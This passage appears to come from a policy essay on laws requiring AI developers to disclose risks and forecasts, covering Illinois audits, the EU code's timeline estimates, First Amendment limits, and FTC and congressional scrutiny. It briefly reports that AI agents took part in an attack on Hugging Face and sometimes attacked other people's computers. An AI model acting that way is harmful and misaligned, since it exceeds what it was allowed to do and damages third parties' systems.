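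From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including anything the developer has redacted from its published documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their procedures to requiring them to show that the procedures work.

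The audit could reach further than that. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with all of Section 10, which contains both the rules on frameworks and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this literally would have to compare executives' public statements with the company's documents, which outsiders have never been able to do. Auditors could also read the task narrowly and check mainly whether the company had followed its framework, since this is easier and their clients would presumably prefer it. Their choice won't be known until the first reports come out.

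Other governments are considering audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work.

### The EU's timeline estimates

Of the four sets of rules, only the EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, directly requires a forecast. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to divide each serious risk into tiers. For each risk, a company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

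The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company might write, for example, that it sees a 10% chance of reaching its next tier for cyberattacks by June 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. It has to justify the figures and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers, which could help a company that fears looking reckless if it gives an early date on its own.

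This meets several of the tests for a useful forecast, especially if the company chooses to give probabilities. Companies must keep their frameworks up to date and reassess them at least once a year, so a regulator could compare successive estimates and see which companies' had been accurate. The code also requires each company to state how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

But the companies write the tiers themselves. If a company's highest tier is a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, its estimate won't cover superintelligence. A company also has to give a date for only the next tier. If it thinks AI will first help amateurs hack into small businesses and then, two years later, take control of power grids, it may have to give a date for only the first.

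The public may never see any of this. A company gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU law requires officials to keep confidential information secret. The code's measure on public transparency requires a company to publish a summary of its framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information, so it could plausibly leave out the dates. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template based mainly on the code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", where a company could publish its estimate.

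The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

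The table compares the rules with the five things a developer could disclose about its expectations.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected dates | Not required | Not required | Not required | Estimate for the next risk tier, for the AI Office |
| Probability of catastrophe | Not required | Not required | Not required | Estimate of each serious risk from a model, in numbers or words, for the AI Office |
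| Reasons for building anyway | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Plan for safety | Published framework | Published framework, "in detail" | Published framework, with yearly audits, from 2028 | Full framework for the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Unreleased capabilities | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Checks during development; report to the AI Office around release |

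The EU's risk estimates cover particular dangers from particular models, not the overall probability of catastrophe that people usually argue about. A company could call each model's risk acceptable and still think that the industry as a whole will probably cause a catastrophe.

### What Kokotajlo, Ball and Anthropic proposed

In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published four proposals in *TIME*, under the title *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They disagreed about how to regulate AI, and Ball had opposed SB 1047, but both wanted the public to know more about what was happening inside the companies. Legislators have since adopted some of their ideas:

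- Companies should tell the public when they first see a major new capability in a model, even before they release it. No state requires this. The confidential summaries of internal risk give officials some of the same information.
- Companies should publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents voluntarily, and the EU code makes signatories give one to the AI Office, but the three state laws don't require it.
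- Companies should publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The states require a framework and summaries of test results, but a company can provide both without ever explaining why they add up to an acceptable level of risk.
- Employees should be able to report dangers without being punished, even if their employer hasn't broken any law. California and Illinois now protect this for staff who work on safety incidents, though only when they report to the authorities or inside the company.

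The first proposal would do the most to narrow the gap between what staff know and what the public knows. It would have required OpenAI to tell the public that it had a model with such abilities before it announced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem. Rivals could learn something from that disclosure, but the company wouldn't have to explain how it had produced the capability.

Anthropic made a more modest proposal in July 2025, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, for each model, a system card, and the law to forbid them to lie about whether they were following the framework. It suggested a revenue threshold of around \$100 million, so its rules would have covered smaller companies than SB 53 does. It didn't propose that companies announce unreleased capabilities or publish forecasts.

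Unlike Anthropic's proposal, California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about the risk itself. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny of its public statements. However, the company already published a framework and system cards, so complying required little new work.

### Why American law can't easily demand a belief

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. It also protects companies, and how much it protects them depends largely on whether the government is requiring them to state a fact or an opinion.

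In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline a lawyer whose advertising said clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Under the ruling, a government can require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services in its advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

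A model's score on a hacking test would fit this description much more easily than a company's opinion that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone. A later case seems to weaken the argument that the opinion is also a kind of fact, since the company's leaders either hold it or don't.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. Although X's definition of hate speech was a fact about X, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought the reports would make companies reveal their opinions on controversial political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and concluded that X would probably win.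 California settled the following year and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

A month before, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The state wouldn't have published these reports, but the court still thought the law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies give their opinions. A law that required AI companies to confidentially give a regulator their estimates of the probability of human extinction could face the same objection.

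Both cases were about moderating other people's speech, which gave the court a particular reason to worry about political pressure, whereas the question of whether a model can hack into a power station is about a product. The government could also claim a far more compelling interest than California had, since it would be trying to prevent mass deaths. A court might well accept these arguments, but a legislator drafting a bill couldn't count on it.

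The safest rules would require companies to disclose things they have measured or done, such as test results, incidents, the share of their research that AI carries out and the size of their largest training run. Requiring forecasts that a company has already written for its board or budget would be only slightly riskier, because the company would be handing over an existing document rather than writing an opinion for the government. Requiring new forecasts like those in the EU code would be riskier still, though a company could make them less a matter of opinion by explaining its method and uncertainty. The hardest rule to defend would be one that required every developer to say how likely it thinks extinction is.

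California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups challenged both laws as compelled speech. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 but not SB 253 while it considered an appeal. The order didn't decide whether either law was constitutional, so it is only weak evidence that judges are more comfortable requiring companies to disclose measurements than predictions.

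A rule about evidence and forecasts could still give a government most of what it needs to know. Officials could ask a company when, for budgeting, it assumes AI will do half of its research, which tests it expects its next model to pass, and what it would do if the model passed them early. An executive who thought superintelligence was two years away would find it hard to answer honestly without hinting at that belief.

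Existing state laws could also face challenges. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers essays and interviews as well as advertisements, and the First Amendment protects some false statements outside advertising. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Legislators who want the public to know more about developers' expectations therefore have a practical reason to begin by requiring companies to disclose facts.

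### How officials have responded

Governors have been more willing than Congress to turn companies' warnings into law. Springfield Business Journal reports that when Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests".

Legislators can also ask executives what they expect. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. On 5 October, the New York City Council heard from AI companies and people who had recently left them, according to KSAT. By then, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reports.

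A hearing avoids much of the constitutional problem, because witnesses answer questions instead of publishing a message the government has prescribed. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but witnesses can legally answer vaguely, as Altman did when Senator Blumenthal asked him about his worst fear. A committee could get more from witnesses by sending written questions in advance that define the event and the date, and publishing the replies side by side.

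The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is also investigating the AI industry. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as industry-wide. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The reports establish that the investigation concerns safety, but they don't specify whether the commission is examining what the companies have said about superintelligence.

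In this area, the FTC usually relies on its power over deception, which lets it act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertised an AI agent as secure, knowing that the agent sometimes attacked other people's computers, would be an obvious target. A forecast about 2030 is a much less natural target, because few people choose a chatbot subscription based on what its maker expects to build several years later.

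The FTC can also order companies to answer detailed questions in writing, even without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their investors and partners, for a study of how large technology companies were investing in AI. A similar order could cover internal forecasts. The FTC would normally keep the answers confidential, but it could publish a summary showing how much the companies' expectations differed, without naming the companies.

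On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company could adopt all of these procedures without telling the public when it expects superintelligence or how dangerous it thinks that would be.

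Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo reports that he has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord may still have some indirect legal effect, because the FTC has often treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception. If a company told customers it was following the accord but had never hired an auditor, the commission could make the same argument.
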